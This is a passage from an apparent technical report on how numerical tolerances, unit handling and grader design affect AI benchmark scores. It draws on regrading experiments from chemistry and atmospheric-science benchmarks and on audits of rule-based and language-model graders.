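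Records of changes are more informative. Düzkar tightened the tolerance for dimensionless quantities after finding that it accepted answers with large errors, so he must have checked the original rule against actual values. Workman and colleagues note the reason for each question's tolerance, and these notes could show how they chose it.

Tong and colleagues tried their scoring on 200 problems and five models, then adjusted the weights of the parts of an answer where scores were too close together or in an unexpected order. This may make a benchmark better at separating models, but it doesn't show that the new weights reflect what matters in engineering. A tolerance chosen in the same way would have the same weakness.

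## Experiments that grade the same answers at several tolerances

Benchmark designers rarely show how their results would change with a different tolerance. They can check this with little extra work by saving the submitted answers and grading them again. If only the tolerance changes, it must be the cause of any change in the score. Asking the models again would be less informative, because a language model often answers the same question differently the second time.

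Wider tolerances doubled one model's score on a chemistry benchmark, but on a set of atmospheric science problems, a tolerance four times as wide added no more than 3.4 percentage points to any model's score.

### A steep rise in chemistry

*QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 language models on 350 chemistry problems, 250 of them from existing benchmarks, including SciBench, and the rest from textbooks.

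Their grading program has two modes. The basic mode accepts a relative error of up to 10⁻⁶, or 0.0001%. If the reference answer is 34.2 and a model answers 34.18, the error is 0.06%, almost 600 times the tolerance.

The default mode compares the number of decimal places in the answer and the reference. Xie and colleagues describe it only briefly, but if it rounds both numbers to the smaller of the two counts, an answer of 34.18 would become 34.2 and pass.

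Like other rules based on decimal places, this one could be too loose for very small answers. On one problem the reference answer was 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and the model Gemma 3 27B answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴. That is about 1,000 times too large, but as Xie and colleagues point out, the difference looks small if the grader just subtracts one number from the other.

The tolerance experiment varied the relative tolerance of the basic mode and averaged several runs of each model. The table shows approximate scores for three models, with their default-mode scores for comparison.

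| Model | Default mode | Strict tolerance | Widest tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 39% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 33% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 17% | 43% |

The default mode gives scores close to those at a strict tolerance. The comparison is rough, because the default scores are averages over seven areas of chemistry and the program may tidy up answers before grading them.

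Xie and colleagues describe strict tolerances as typically below 2%, but their text doesn't state the widest one, which makes the rise hard to interpret. If the widest tolerance were 5%, many of the extra passes could come from rounding or slightly different constants, but at 50% they would include answers that chemists would reject. The experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on the tolerance, but it can't show which score best reflects a model's ability in chemistry.

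### A flat curve in atmospheric science

Ran and colleagues built AtmosCoder-Bench, which requires models to write a program that calculates the answer. To find out how much easier multiple-choice questions are, they tested models on 670 multiple-choice problems from another benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, with and without the options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but without the options its programs got only 60.0% right at a 5% tolerance.

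Near misses could have explained part of that gap, so Ran and colleagues graded the programs' outputs again at 10% and 20%, after converting units where necessary:

| Model | 5% | 10% | 20% | Gain from 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 55.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 2.5 |
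| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.9 | 2.6 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wider tolerance closes 1.9 points of a 34.5-point gap, so near misses explain only a small part of it. Ran and colleagues noticed that models often calculated a badly wrong value and then picked the nearest option. Picking the nearest option gives a multiple-choice question a tolerance equal to half the distance between the right option and its neighbour, which can be far more than 20%.

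Faulty reference answers had a much larger effect than the tolerance. The 670 problems come from 67 templates, each with ten sets of input values, and an audit found defects in 19 templates. Excluding those 19 raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's score at 5% tolerance from 60.0% to 78.3%, and the other five models gain between 6 and 17 points. The audit may also have removed some unusually hard problems, since one of its criteria was disagreement between two models that solved the problem independently. But for nine of the 19 templates, both models' answers contradicted the reference answer.

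Ran and colleagues conclude that the failures are real errors of derivation, because so few of them are close to the reference. Results on the full set don't justify that conclusion, since a correct answer marked against a wrong reference can also be far away. The 480 problems that remain after the audit give better support, because widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% adds 1.5 to 3.4 points on them.

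The small gains may also depend on very few problems. A gain of 1.9 points is about 13 of the 670 answers, and ten of the 670 can come from one template. If a model makes the same 15% error in every version of that template, its score rises by 1.5 points when the tolerance is loosened from 10% to 20%.

### Why the two curves differ

The score at a tolerance τ is the share of answers whose relative error is at most τ. When the tolerance widens from τ₁ to τ₂, the score rises by

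(number of answers with an error above τ₁ and up to τ₂) / (total number of answers)

Answers with errors outside that band have no effect, whether they are perfect or absurd.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with these errors:

0%, 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3%, 12%, 60%, 400%

| Tolerance | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

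For the same ten answers, the score more than triples as the tolerance widens from 0.1% to 5%, but rises by only one answer from 5% to 20%. A steep or flat curve can therefore reflect the strictest tolerance the researcher tried. Xie and colleagues included very strict tolerances, while the narrowest in the table from Ran and colleagues is 5%.

A strict tolerance can reject many correct answers when the reference answers are rounded. If a textbook rounds its answer to three significant figures, a solver who doesn't round may differ from it by up to 0.5%. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that solver would pass on fewer than one in 500 problems, assuming the dropped digits are random. A solver who rounds to three figures as the textbook did would pass every time, so a tolerance this strict mostly tests whether the two rounded in the same way.

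The effect of a wider tolerance also depends on how the solver calculates. The models in QCBench wrote out their solutions step by step and could have rounded at each step. In the atmospheric experiment, a computer ran the models' programs and carried about 16 digits throughout. This removes most intermediate rounding, so there are fewer small errors that a wider tolerance would accept.

Rounding may not cause most of the rise in QCBench scores. Xie and colleagues describe the scores as stable at strict tolerances, but they may mean only that scores varied little between runs. If the scores also stay flat until the tolerance reaches about 2%, rounding the final answer to three figures can't be the main cause, because it changes an answer by at most 0.5%. More likely causes would then be rounding to two figures, rounding in intermediate steps, different constants and real mistakes. A list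 of the individual errors would show which of these causes matter most.

### What a wider tolerance lets in

Some answers from AtmosCoder-Bench's problems show what can fall between the 5% and 20% tolerances. One problem asks for the diameters of particles with two, three and four electric charges that drift through air as readily as a given particle with one charge. As in the earlier particle problems, the solver has to repeat the calculation until the values settle. The correct diameters are 151.56, 196.38 and 238.14 nm.

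Ran and colleagues count a problem as passed only if every requested quantity is within the tolerance, so the result depends on the largest error. The table shows results at three tolerances for answers that models gave without running code. Some models have a reasoning setting that lets them work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Diameters given (nm) | Largest error | 5% | 10% | 20% |
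|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 151.7, 196.6, 238.6 | 0.2% | pass | pass | pass |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning on | 160.0, 216.0, 270.0 | 13.4% | fail | fail | pass |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning on | 161.8, 219.7, 275.9 | 15.9% | fail | fail | pass |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 178.7, 254.1, 328.1 | 37.8% | fail | fail | fail |

Only the first model completed the calculation. The other three stopped early, and a 20% tolerance would pass two of them.

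In another problem, a 20% tolerance would pass two answers and fail a third that contains the same mistake. The problem is to find how far a layer of moist air must rise before fog forms, and the reference answer is 0.763 km. Three models divided the gap between the temperature and the dew point by 9.8 °C per kilometre, the rate at which rising air cools. They did not account for the dew point, which also falls by about 2 °C per kilometre as the air rises. Two versions of Qwen gave 0.62 km, which is 18.7% low and would pass. GPT-5.5 gave 0.61 km, which is 20.03% low and would fail.

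Benchmark designers can avoid such cases by choosing problems in which the likely mistakes are large. Ran and colleagues did this for a separate set of 67 trick problems, each altered so that the usual method no longer works. They kept a problem only if the usual method gave an answer much further from the reference than the 5% tolerance. In the problems they kept, that answer is off by 13% to 880%, with a median of 65%. For problems like these, choosing a tolerance of 2%, 5% or 10% makes little difference to whether the grader catches this kind of mistake.

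### Scores and rankings

A change in tolerance can alter every score without changing which model is best. For two models to swap places, the lower-scoring one must gain more than the other by more than the gap between them. When the tolerance in the atmospheric experiment is loosened from 5% to 20%, the models gain between 1.9 and 3.4 points, so no model gains more than 1.5 points on another. The closest two models are 3.4 points apart at 5%, so the ranking stays the same.

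In QCBench the gains are larger and vary more between models, at about 30 points for Grok-3, 33 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26 for Llama 3.3 70B. Grok-3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash shrinks from about 5 points to 2. Models that start closer together could easily swap ranks.

Researchers often summarise such changes with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it is

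ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each model moves. Xie and colleagues describe the rankings in QCBench as relatively stable by this measure, although they also note that the gap between the best and worst models widens. At a strict tolerance, the best models score above 42% and the weakest below 17%. At the widest, the best exceed 80% and the weakest don't reach 50%.

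*JevBench* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of rankings, though not for scientific answers. It tests whether the probabilities that 21 models assign are consistent with the laws of probability, and a test passes if the violation is at most 0.05. The stored violations can be graded again at other tolerances:

| Tolerance | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | one model rises 14 places |
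| 0.03 to 0.1 | almost the same order as at 0.05 (correlation 0.95 or higher); the largest shift is 4 places |
| 0.2 | rank correlation falls to 0.60; one model rises 15 places |

The model that rises 15 places does so because two-thirds of its violations lie between 0.05 and 0.2. If one of 21 models rose 15 places and the 15 it overtook each dropped one, the correlation would still be 0.84, so other models must have changed order too to produce the whole fall in the correlation. At a tolerance of 0.2 the average score is 87.2%, and when scores are crowded together, small differences in gain can reorder them.

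Averaging each model's score over many tolerances makes the results depend less on any single one. In *JevBench*, averaging over tolerances from 0.001 to 0.2 gives a ranking that correlates at 0.98 with the original. Someone still has to choose the range, but a poor choice at one end distorts the scores less than a poor choice of a single tolerance would.

Whether a change in scores matters depends on how people use the scores. Someone choosing between Grok-3 and Llama 3.3 70B for chemistry would pick Grok-3 at either end of QCBench's tolerance range. But if they required a model to solve at least half the problems, they would reject Grok-3 at a strict tolerance and accept it at the widest. Comparing scores from two benchmarks with different tolerances is also risky, since one may look harder only because its grader is stricter.

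### What a plateau can and can't show

Ran and colleagues say their 5% tolerance lies on a plateau, a range over which the score barely changes. This helps answer the concern that they tuned the tolerance to produce a particular result. However, the figures they report for the external problems start at 5%, so these support the claim only for wider tolerances. In the example with ten errors, the score is also level from 5% to 10%, but falls from seven to five at 1%.

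The plateau was also measured on the external problems, and AtmosCoder-Bench's own 436 problems may behave differently. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 97.6% on those 436 at a 5% tolerance. A wider tolerance could add at most 2.4 points, so we would learn almost nothing from a flat curve above 5%. A tighter tolerance would be a better test because it could show how many of the passing answers are only roughly right.

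Even a wide plateau doesn't show that the tolerance is correct. Wrong answers that are close to the reference pass at every tolerance on the plateau. The student who misread the hoist's height and got 296.8 J is 0.8% off, so regrading at 5%, 10% and 20% wouldn't reveal the mistake. Correct answers can also fail at every tolerance if the reference is wrong or uses a different convention.

*JevBench* includes a baseline that treats all options as equally likely. It scores 89.4% at every tolerance up to 0.1, because its errors on the laws it breaks are between 0.15 and 0.25. It also beats every model at every tolerance in the experiment. Equal probabilities don't indicate which option is right, so a high score on this test doesn't mean that the probabilities are useful.

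To find out whether a 5% tolerance is better than 20%, someone would have to check which of the answers that fail at 5% but pass at 20% are correct. Ran and colleagues could do this because they have the program behind each answer. Across the six models, there are only about 100 such answers, few enough for an expert to read every program.

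## How units change what a tolerance means

A tolerance works only if the submitted answer and the reference answer are in the same unit. The hoist in the lifted-mass problem raises its load 12.0 m, which is 39.37 feet. A student who gives the height as 39.4 feet is right, but a grader who compares 39.4 with 12.0 finds an error of 228%. Even after a correct conversion, the same percentage tolerance can be strict on one scale and very loose on another.

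### Converting before comparing

A grader that handles units works in four steps. With a reference of 12.0 m, a tolerance of 1% and an answer of 39.4 ft, they are:

1. Read the number and the unit separately, as 39.4 and "ft".
2. Check that both units measure the same kind of quantity. Feet and metres both measure length, so the grader continues. An answer of 12.0 kg would fail here, although its number matches.
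3. Convert the answer to the reference unit: 39.4 × 0.3048 = 12.009 m.
4. Apply the tolerance. The answer is 0.08% too high, so it passes.

Nusrat follows this order and leaves the conversion to Pint, a Python library for physical quantities. Ran and colleagues instead use a fixed table of conversion factors, which covers both compound units and scales that have different zero points, such as Celsius and kelvin.

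A relative tolerance gives the same result in metres and in feet. Changing the unit multiplies both numbers by the same factor k, which cancels:

|kx − kr| / |kr| = |x − r| / |r|

An absolute tolerance has units, so a grader who converts the answer and the reference must convert the tolerance too. A tolerance of 0.1 m is 0.33 ft. Converting both numbers to feet but leaving the tolerance at 0.1 makes the test more than three times as strict. An answer of 12.05 m that differs from the reference by 0.05 m passes in meters, but the difference in feet is 0.16, so it fails.

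ThermoQA's allowance of ±0.5, for example, accepts almost any specific volume in cubic metres per kilogram. If the question about water had asked for litres per kilogram, the reference would have been 5.994, and ±0.5 would have allowed an error of only 8.3%.

Units also matter when the reference answer is zero. In that case, Ran and colleagues accept any answer with an absolute value of up to 0.05. For a distance, that allows an error of 5 cm if the program works in metres and 50 m if it works in kilometres.

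Significant-figure tests also depend on the unit. Rounding to three figures can change a length of about 12.0 m by up to 0.42%, but it can change the same length in feet, 39.4 ft, by only 0.13%. A grader who requires three matching figures is therefore stricter with a student who works in feet.

### Temperature

A percentage tolerance allows the same range of answers after a unit conversion only if the conversion is pure multiplication. Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin have different zero points, so converting between them also involves adding or subtracting a number, and the same percentage allows a different range in each. The table applies a 5% tolerance to the same temperature on each scale.

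| Reference answer | 5% of the reference | The same allowance in Celsius degrees | Accepted range in °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 1 °C | 1.0 | 19.0 to 21.0 |
| 68 °F | 3.4 °F | 1.9 | 18.1 to 21.9 |
| 293.15 K | 14.7 K | 14.7 | 5.3 to 34.7 |

A 5% tolerance on the temperature in kelvin suits some purposes. The volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature in kelvin, so a 5% error in one gives a 5% error in the other. But if the question asks for the final temperature of a mixture of hot and cold water, few teachers would accept 34 °C instead of 20 °C, even though the two differ by less than 5% in kelvin.

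Percentage tolerances calculated in Celsius and kelvin differ proportionally less at high temperatures. At 1,000 °C, a 5% tolerance is 50 degrees when calculated in Celsius and 64 when calculated in kelvin. Near freezing, at a reference of 0.1 °C, the Celsius tolerance is only 0.005 degrees.

Converting every temperature to one scale before applying a percentage tolerance therefore changes how strict the check is. Ran and colleagues convert both values to a standard form and then allow 5%, but they don't specify the temperature scale in their description of the grading. An absolute tolerance such as ±0.5 °C avoids the problem, because a Celsius degree and a kelvin are the same size.

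Temperature differences need separate treatment because a rise of 20 °C is also a rise of 20 K, with no offset to add. If the reference is a rise of 20 K and a student enters 20 °C, a program that treats the entry as an ordinary temperature converts it to 293.15 K and rejects a correct answer. The unit alone doesn't determine which conversion is right, so the question's author has to specify it.

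Solvers make mistakes with temperature scales too. To calibrate a treatment beam, a medical physicist corrects the reading using the ratio of the air temperature to a standard 22 °C, with both in kelvin. At 24.1 °C, the correct ratio is 1.007, but someone who forgets to convert to kelvin gets 24.1/22 = 1.095. Nusrat found that a grader who sees only the final dose would reject about 95% of the answers containing this mistake. The answers that pass would typically come from rooms very close to 22 °C, where both ratios are nearly 1.

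### pH

The pH of a solution is minus the base-10 logarithm of its hydrogen-ion concentration in moles per litre. A change of d in pH multiplies or divides the concentration by 10ᵈ, so a percentage of the pH has no fixed meaning for the concentration:

| pH | 5% of the pH | Resulting factor in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| 7.00 | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| 12.00 | 0.60 | 4.0 |

For pH 7.00, a 5% tolerance accepts any concentration from less than half the correct value to more than double it.

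A 5% tolerance on pH can hide a real mistake. Suppose a student must find the pH of a 0.0050 mol/L calcium hydroxide solution. Each unit of calcium hydroxide releases two hydroxide ions, so the hydroxide concentration is 0.010 mol/L and the pH is 12.00. A student who forgets the factor of two gets 11.70, which is only 2.5% too low and passes, although the student's hydroxide concentration is half the correct one.

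The result would be different if the question asked for pOH, the corresponding measure for hydroxide ions. At 25 °C, pH and pOH add up to 14, so the same solution has a pOH of 2.00. A student who makes the same mistake of forgetting the factor of two gets 2.30, which is 15% too high and fails.

An absolute tolerance works better here as well, because a fixed error in pH corresponds to the same percentage error in concentration at every pH. A grader who wants to allow about 5% in concentration can allow ±0.02 in pH, since log₁₀ 1.05 is 0.021.

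### Units that match when the quantities don't

A dimension check reduces both units to basic ones, such as kilograms, metres and seconds, and compares them. This catches an energy given in kilograms, but it can't distinguish between quantities with the same dimensions, such as the turning force on a bolt, in newton-metres, and an energy in joules.

The gray and the sievert are another example, and confusing them is more dangerous. Both reduce to joules per kilogram. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, while the sievert adjusts this for how harmful that type of radiation is. Nusrat therefore added a rule that treats them as different quantities, so a dose in sieverts fails when the reference is in grays.

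Nusrat tested the grader by giving it reference answers in other units. The grader accepted all 7,334 answers in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 in an incompatible one. This is good evidence that the conversions work, but a program made these test answers, and AI models write units in more varied ways.

Reading the unit was harder than converting it. Nusrat lists seven answer formats that earlier versions of the grader got wrong, and five of them involve how the unit is written. One is "2.956 mm Al", where "Al" only identifies the material as aluminium. Another is "Gy/100 MU", where MU stands for monitor units, a measure of how much radiation a treatment machine delivers. An output of 1.018 Gy per 100 MU is the same as 1.018 cGy per MU, but a program that ignored the 100 would read the output as a hundred times larger. The current version allows a count like this in the denominator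 and treats any other number inside a unit as invalid.

An answer can have the correct unit and still give the wrong quantity. Some of Nusrat's problems ask for the monitor units needed for one treatment session. A solver who gives the total for the whole course passes the unit check, but if the course has 30 sessions, the number is 30 times too large and fails the tolerance check.

### Missing and wrong units

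Graders can fail an answer without a unit, assume that it is in the reference unit, or deduct part of the marks.

Ran and colleagues convert units only when both the answer and the reference state one. Otherwise they compare the numbers directly, effectively assuming the answer is in the reference unit.

Xie and colleagues try to prevent the problem by adding a sentence to the question that names the required unit. They also tell the model to put only the number in the answer box and write the unit after it. If the original question has no unit, they treat the answer as dimensionless. That is right for a ratio, but if someone left the unit out by accident, a model could answer in grams when the reference is in kilograms.

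Desire2Learn, a course platform, allows partial credit. According to its help page *Creating significant figures questions*, the instructor enters the expected unit and sets the percentage of points it is worth, and the software looks for that text in the answer. The page describes no unit conversion, although an instructor can write a pattern that covers several spellings. Instructors can also tell the software to ignore capitalization, which is risky because mW means milliwatts and MW means megawatts, a billion times more. Human examiners at the astronomy olympiad also treat units as part of the score, deducting half a point when they are missing.

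The table shows how four possible rules would treat answers to the lifted-mass problem, with a reference of 294.3 J and a tolerance of 1%. In the last column, the unit is worth 20% of the points and must match "J" exactly.

| Answer | Unit required, then converted | Missing unit assumed, others converted | Number only | Unit worth 20%, no conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 J | pass | pass | pass | 100% |
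| 0.294 kJ | pass | pass | fail | 0% |
| 294 | fail | pass | pass | 80% |
| 294 kJ | fail | fail | pass | 80% |
| 294 W | fail | fail | pass | 80% |

The last two columns reject 0.294 kJ, which is correct, but give most or all of the credit to 294 kJ, which is a thousand times too large. A grader who doesn't convert units should therefore at least name the required unit in the question.

The main argument for failing an answer without a unit is that the number alone doesn't specify a physical quantity. An energy of 294 could mean 294 J or 294 calories, which is 1,230 J. Unit mistakes can also be serious in practice. One mistake on Nusrat's list is reading a calibration factor in centigrays per nanocoulomb as grays per nanocoulomb, which makes the calculated dose 100 times too large.

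The argument for leniency is that a student may do all the physics correctly and then forget to write "J". If the grader gives no marks, this student gets the same score as one who couldn't start the problem. A benchmark with this rule would partly measure how well models follow formatting instructions.

Whether to accept a number without a unit depends on the question. If the question asks for the energy in joules, "294" is unambiguous and there is little reason to fail it. If the solver can choose the unit, the number can't be interpreted without it. Partial credit makes sense when the teacher wants to test both calculation and the use of units, but the software should convert units first, or it will penalise correct answers such as 0.294 kJ.

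A grader can be too lenient by accepting any answer that would be right in some other unit. Ran and colleagues check whether changing the unit would turn a wrong answer into the reference value, but only to screen the problems they use as evidence of what models can't do. The same check would hide serious mistakes if it were used as a grading rule. Three of the nine wrong answers from the four best models in Nusrat's study were radiation doses ten times too large or too small.

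### How often units cause grading errors

Researchers often report that graders reject correct answers because of their units. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a rule-based grader that fails to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, in *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset*, describe the same problem with 600 nm and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. They added conversion rules and also trained a model judge on different ways of writing the same physics answer. But the accuracy they report also covers other differences between answers, such as algebraic simplification, so it doesn't show how many errors units caused.

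Ran and colleagues audited 67 problem templates in AtmosSci-Bench, and their first checks flagged 21 as faulty. A final check that took units into account cleared two of the 21, because their reference answers were correct but in a different unit. Units therefore caused about 10% of the flags, and without the final check the audit would have wrongly counted 3% of all templates as faulty. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark. It also covers mistakes in checking reference answers, and such mistakes may not be equally common in grading submitted answers.

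The evidence is better on whether a tolerance catches solvers' unit mistakes. Nusrat's list includes 11 of them, such as treating seconds as hours. For 10 of the 11, a grader who sees only the final number would reject at least 95% of the resulting answers at every difficulty level. Most unit mistakes change the answer by a large factor, so choosing a tolerance of 1% or 5% makes little difference.

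The exception is reading minutes as decimal hours, such as taking 20 hours 30 minutes as 20.30 hours. In the hardest problems of this type, the grader would catch this error only 9% of the time. These problems ask how much technetium, a radioactive substance used in medical scans, has built up in a container as its parent element decays. The amount peaks after about 23 hours and changes slowly around then, so a 12-minute error at 20.5 hours changes the answer by less than 0.1%.

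## Tests of rule-based and language-model graders on numerical answers

A rule-based grader applies its tolerance as a formula, so the same answer always gets the same verdict. A model judge follows instructions in ordinary language. If these don't give a numerical tolerance, the judge has to decide how close the answer must be. But it can recognise correct answers in forms that a rule-based grader's programmers didn't anticipate.

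### What instructions to model judges leave open

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained a model judge for scientific answers and published its instructions. The judge is told to mark a number correct if it is "equal under rounding tolerance" and to mark an answer incorrect if there is "any deviation from gold" (the reference answer). The instructions don't specify the tolerance as a percentage or a number of digits. If the reference is 294.3 J and a student answers 294 J, the answer could pass under the first instruction and fail under the second.

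To test how much the wording of the instructions matters, Zheng and colleagues also tried instructions adapted from xVerify, another trained judge. These tell the judge to accept answers in different formats if they are "mathematically equivalent", and don't mention rounding. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) explains that SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, originally required a number to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference.

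The table applies a literal reading of each wording to the lifted-mass problem, next to a 1% tolerance in code.

| Answer (reference 294.3 J) | Code, 1% | "equal under rounding tolerance" | "mathematically equivalent" | "correct to the last significant figure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294.34 J | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 294 J | pass | probably pass | fail | fail |
| 290 J | fail | unclear | fail | fail |
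| 300 J | fail | unclear | fail | fail |
| 306 J | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The unclear verdicts depend on how many figures a solver may drop. Rounding 294.3 to two figures gives 290 and rounding it to one gives 300, so a lenient judge could pass both. It would then accept the answer of a student who took g as 10 m/s², but only by treating a different convention as rounding. Judges may not follow their instructions literally, and many would probably accept 294 J under any of these wordings.

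Zheng and colleagues tell their model judge to compare only the final answers and ignore errors in the reasoning, so it does not use the working to distinguish a mistake from a rounding difference, as a model judge in principle could. They also tell it that the reference is always correct, so a faulty reference causes false rejections, as it does with a rule-based grader.

Changing the instructions can change a judge's accuracy considerably. On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of answers that are difficult to grade, the general-purpose model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gave the correct verdict 88.7% of the time with the instructions from Zheng and colleagues and 75.4% with the adapted ones. GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell by 6.4 points on the same set but rose by 7.8 points on the scientific answers that Zheng and colleagues collected. The accuracy of the judge they trained changed by less than 1 point on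 both sets. The two sets of instructions differ in many ways and the answers aren't all numerical, so these results don't show how much the wording about rounding mattered.

### Writing the range into the reference answer

Haas and colleagues looked for responses that the SimpleQA judge graded inconsistently by having it grade each one ten times, on a setting that makes a model's output more random, and reading those with the most disagreement. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and the response was three stars a minute, or 180 an hour.

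The old instruction doesn't determine whether 180 is correct when compared with 200, because the zeros in 200 may or may not be significant. If only the 2 is significant, 180 is correct because it rounds to 200, but if all three digits are significant, it is wrong.

Haas and colleagues dropped the instruction and wrote an accepted range into each numerical reference instead, such as "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)". A model still does the grading, but it only has to check whether the answer is between two stated limits. The width of the range depends on the type of quantity:

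| Category | Typical answers | Margin | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | codes, identifiers and errors in the data | none | 16 (8%) |
| Exact match | counts up to 50 and quantities with an exact value | 0 | 89 (44%) |
| Small margin | measurements and counts from 51 to 10,000 | about 1% | 84 (42%) |
| Large margin | large-scale measurements and totals above 10,000 | about 5% | 12 (6%) |

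Solvers have to recall these numbers rather than calculate them as they would in a scientific problem, but the categories show how tolerance can jump when it depends largely on the size of the answer. Taken literally, they allow an error of 100 for a reference of 10,000 and about 500 for a reference of 10,001. Counts from 51 to 99 still need an exact match because 1% of each is less than 1.

The published ranges don't always follow the categories. For a 105 km cycling race, the range is 103 to 107 km, or 1.9% either way. The response of 103 km passes, but would fail with a 1% margin. The longitude of Lilongwe has a much narrower range, from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees around a reference of 33.7738. A 1% margin would allow about a third of a degree either way, or roughly 36 km on the ground. Both departures from the table seem sensible and suggest that the researchers or their software considered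 the individual question as well as the category.

One range allows for two ways of counting days. The reference for a judge's time in office is 1 year and 161 days, and a response of 1 year and 162 days now passes. The dates in the response give 161 days if the solver leaves out the first day and 162 if they count both the first and the last.

Other ranges may be too generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet the range accepts answers more than 105,000 off. The range for the 8,282 volunteers accepts 8,333, which isn't a rounded form of 8,282. That figure may come from another source, but it could also be a good guess.

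Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when the ranges were added. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and the two are almost equal for a model that attempts nearly every question. The rise therefore corresponds to about 20 questions, roughly a tenth of the 201 numerical answers in the table. GPT-5 and o3 are 0.4 points apart in the published ranking, so a change of this size could reorder models with similar scores.

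### Edits that reveal a grader's mistakes

Tests of graders usually need a person or a stronger model to decide which verdicts are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this by editing reference answers in ways that have a known effect on their meaning. If the reference answer is 12, a grader that rejects "12." has made a false rejection, because the added full stop doesn't change the value, and a grader that accepts 13 has made a false acceptance.

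The audit covers 307,420 verdicts from four rule-based graders, based on 4,990 answers to mathematics problems and 43 kinds of edit. It counts an error against a grader only if the grader is supposed to handle that kind of edit. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the edited answers that kept their meaning. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections by math-verify, a widely used grading program, at its default setting.

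The graders' acceptance rates for scientific notation also varied, from 0% to 100%. The audit doesn't count this as a fault, because some of the programs weren't designed to parse scientific notation. But a physics benchmark that used one of those programs could reject 2.943 × 10² J when the reference is 294.3 J, however wide the numerical tolerance.

The most striking false acceptances came from the grader described earlier, whose relative tolerance of 0.01% lets through whole numbers that are off by one once the reference reaches 10,000. It first looks for identical text, then applies the tolerance, and finally checks whether the two expressions are algebraically equal. Its results for off-by-one answers were:

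| Reference answer | Off-by-one answers graded | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0 |
| 10,000 or above | 206 | 206 |

Overall, the grader accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, which is the share of references in the test that were 10,000 or more. With a different mix of small and large numbers, the rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The other three graders rejected every off-by-one answer, even when the reference was above 100,000 and the error was less than 0.001%. This is correct for counts, but graders this strict would presumably also reject 294 J when the reference is 294.3 J. The grader with the 0.01% tolerance would reject that answer too, so its tolerance is too loose for large counts and too strict for an ordinary rounded measurement.

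Testing a grader with edits that either keep an answer's meaning or make it wrong can't determine what the tolerance for a measurement should be. Rounding 294.3 to 294 changes the value slightly, so it doesn't keep the meaning, but it doesn't clearly make the answer wrong either. Someone has to decide how much rounding is acceptable before the grader's verdict on 294 can count as an error.

Zheng and colleagues also built their test partly from edited answers, but they asked language models to write the edits. The chemistry instructions include sample outputs for a reaction temperature of 80 °C, such as 353 K, "70–90 °C", "room temperature" and "ice bath". Only the first is close to an exact conversion, and the last two are wrong. Human experts therefore had to label the edited answers, and they counted two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other. This rule works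 for 7.16 mm and 7,160 µm, but it doesn't determine whether 7.2 mm is close enough to 7.16 mm.

### How often each kind of grader is wrong

Huang and colleagues compared rule-based and language-model graders on answers to mathematics problems. They collected 8,000 responses from language models and used GPT-4o to label each one correct or incorrect, after confirming that it usually agreed with human annotators. They tested three rule-based graders on the responses from one of the stronger models. More than 99% of the answers these graders accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest set of problems.

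Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based grader rejected were correct. This is compatible with the 14% figure, which is a share of correct answers rather than of rejected ones. For example, if 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a grader rejects 14% of those (112) along with all 200 wrong answers, 36% of the 312 rejected answers are correct.

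These are mathematics problems, which often have exact answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often graders would make mistakes on physics problems with rounded data. Huang and colleagues also tested one of the rule-based graders on general science questions, where it recognised only 47% of correct answers. Those questions have many kinds of answer, and it isn't clear from this figure how many of the false rejections were numbers just outside a tolerance.

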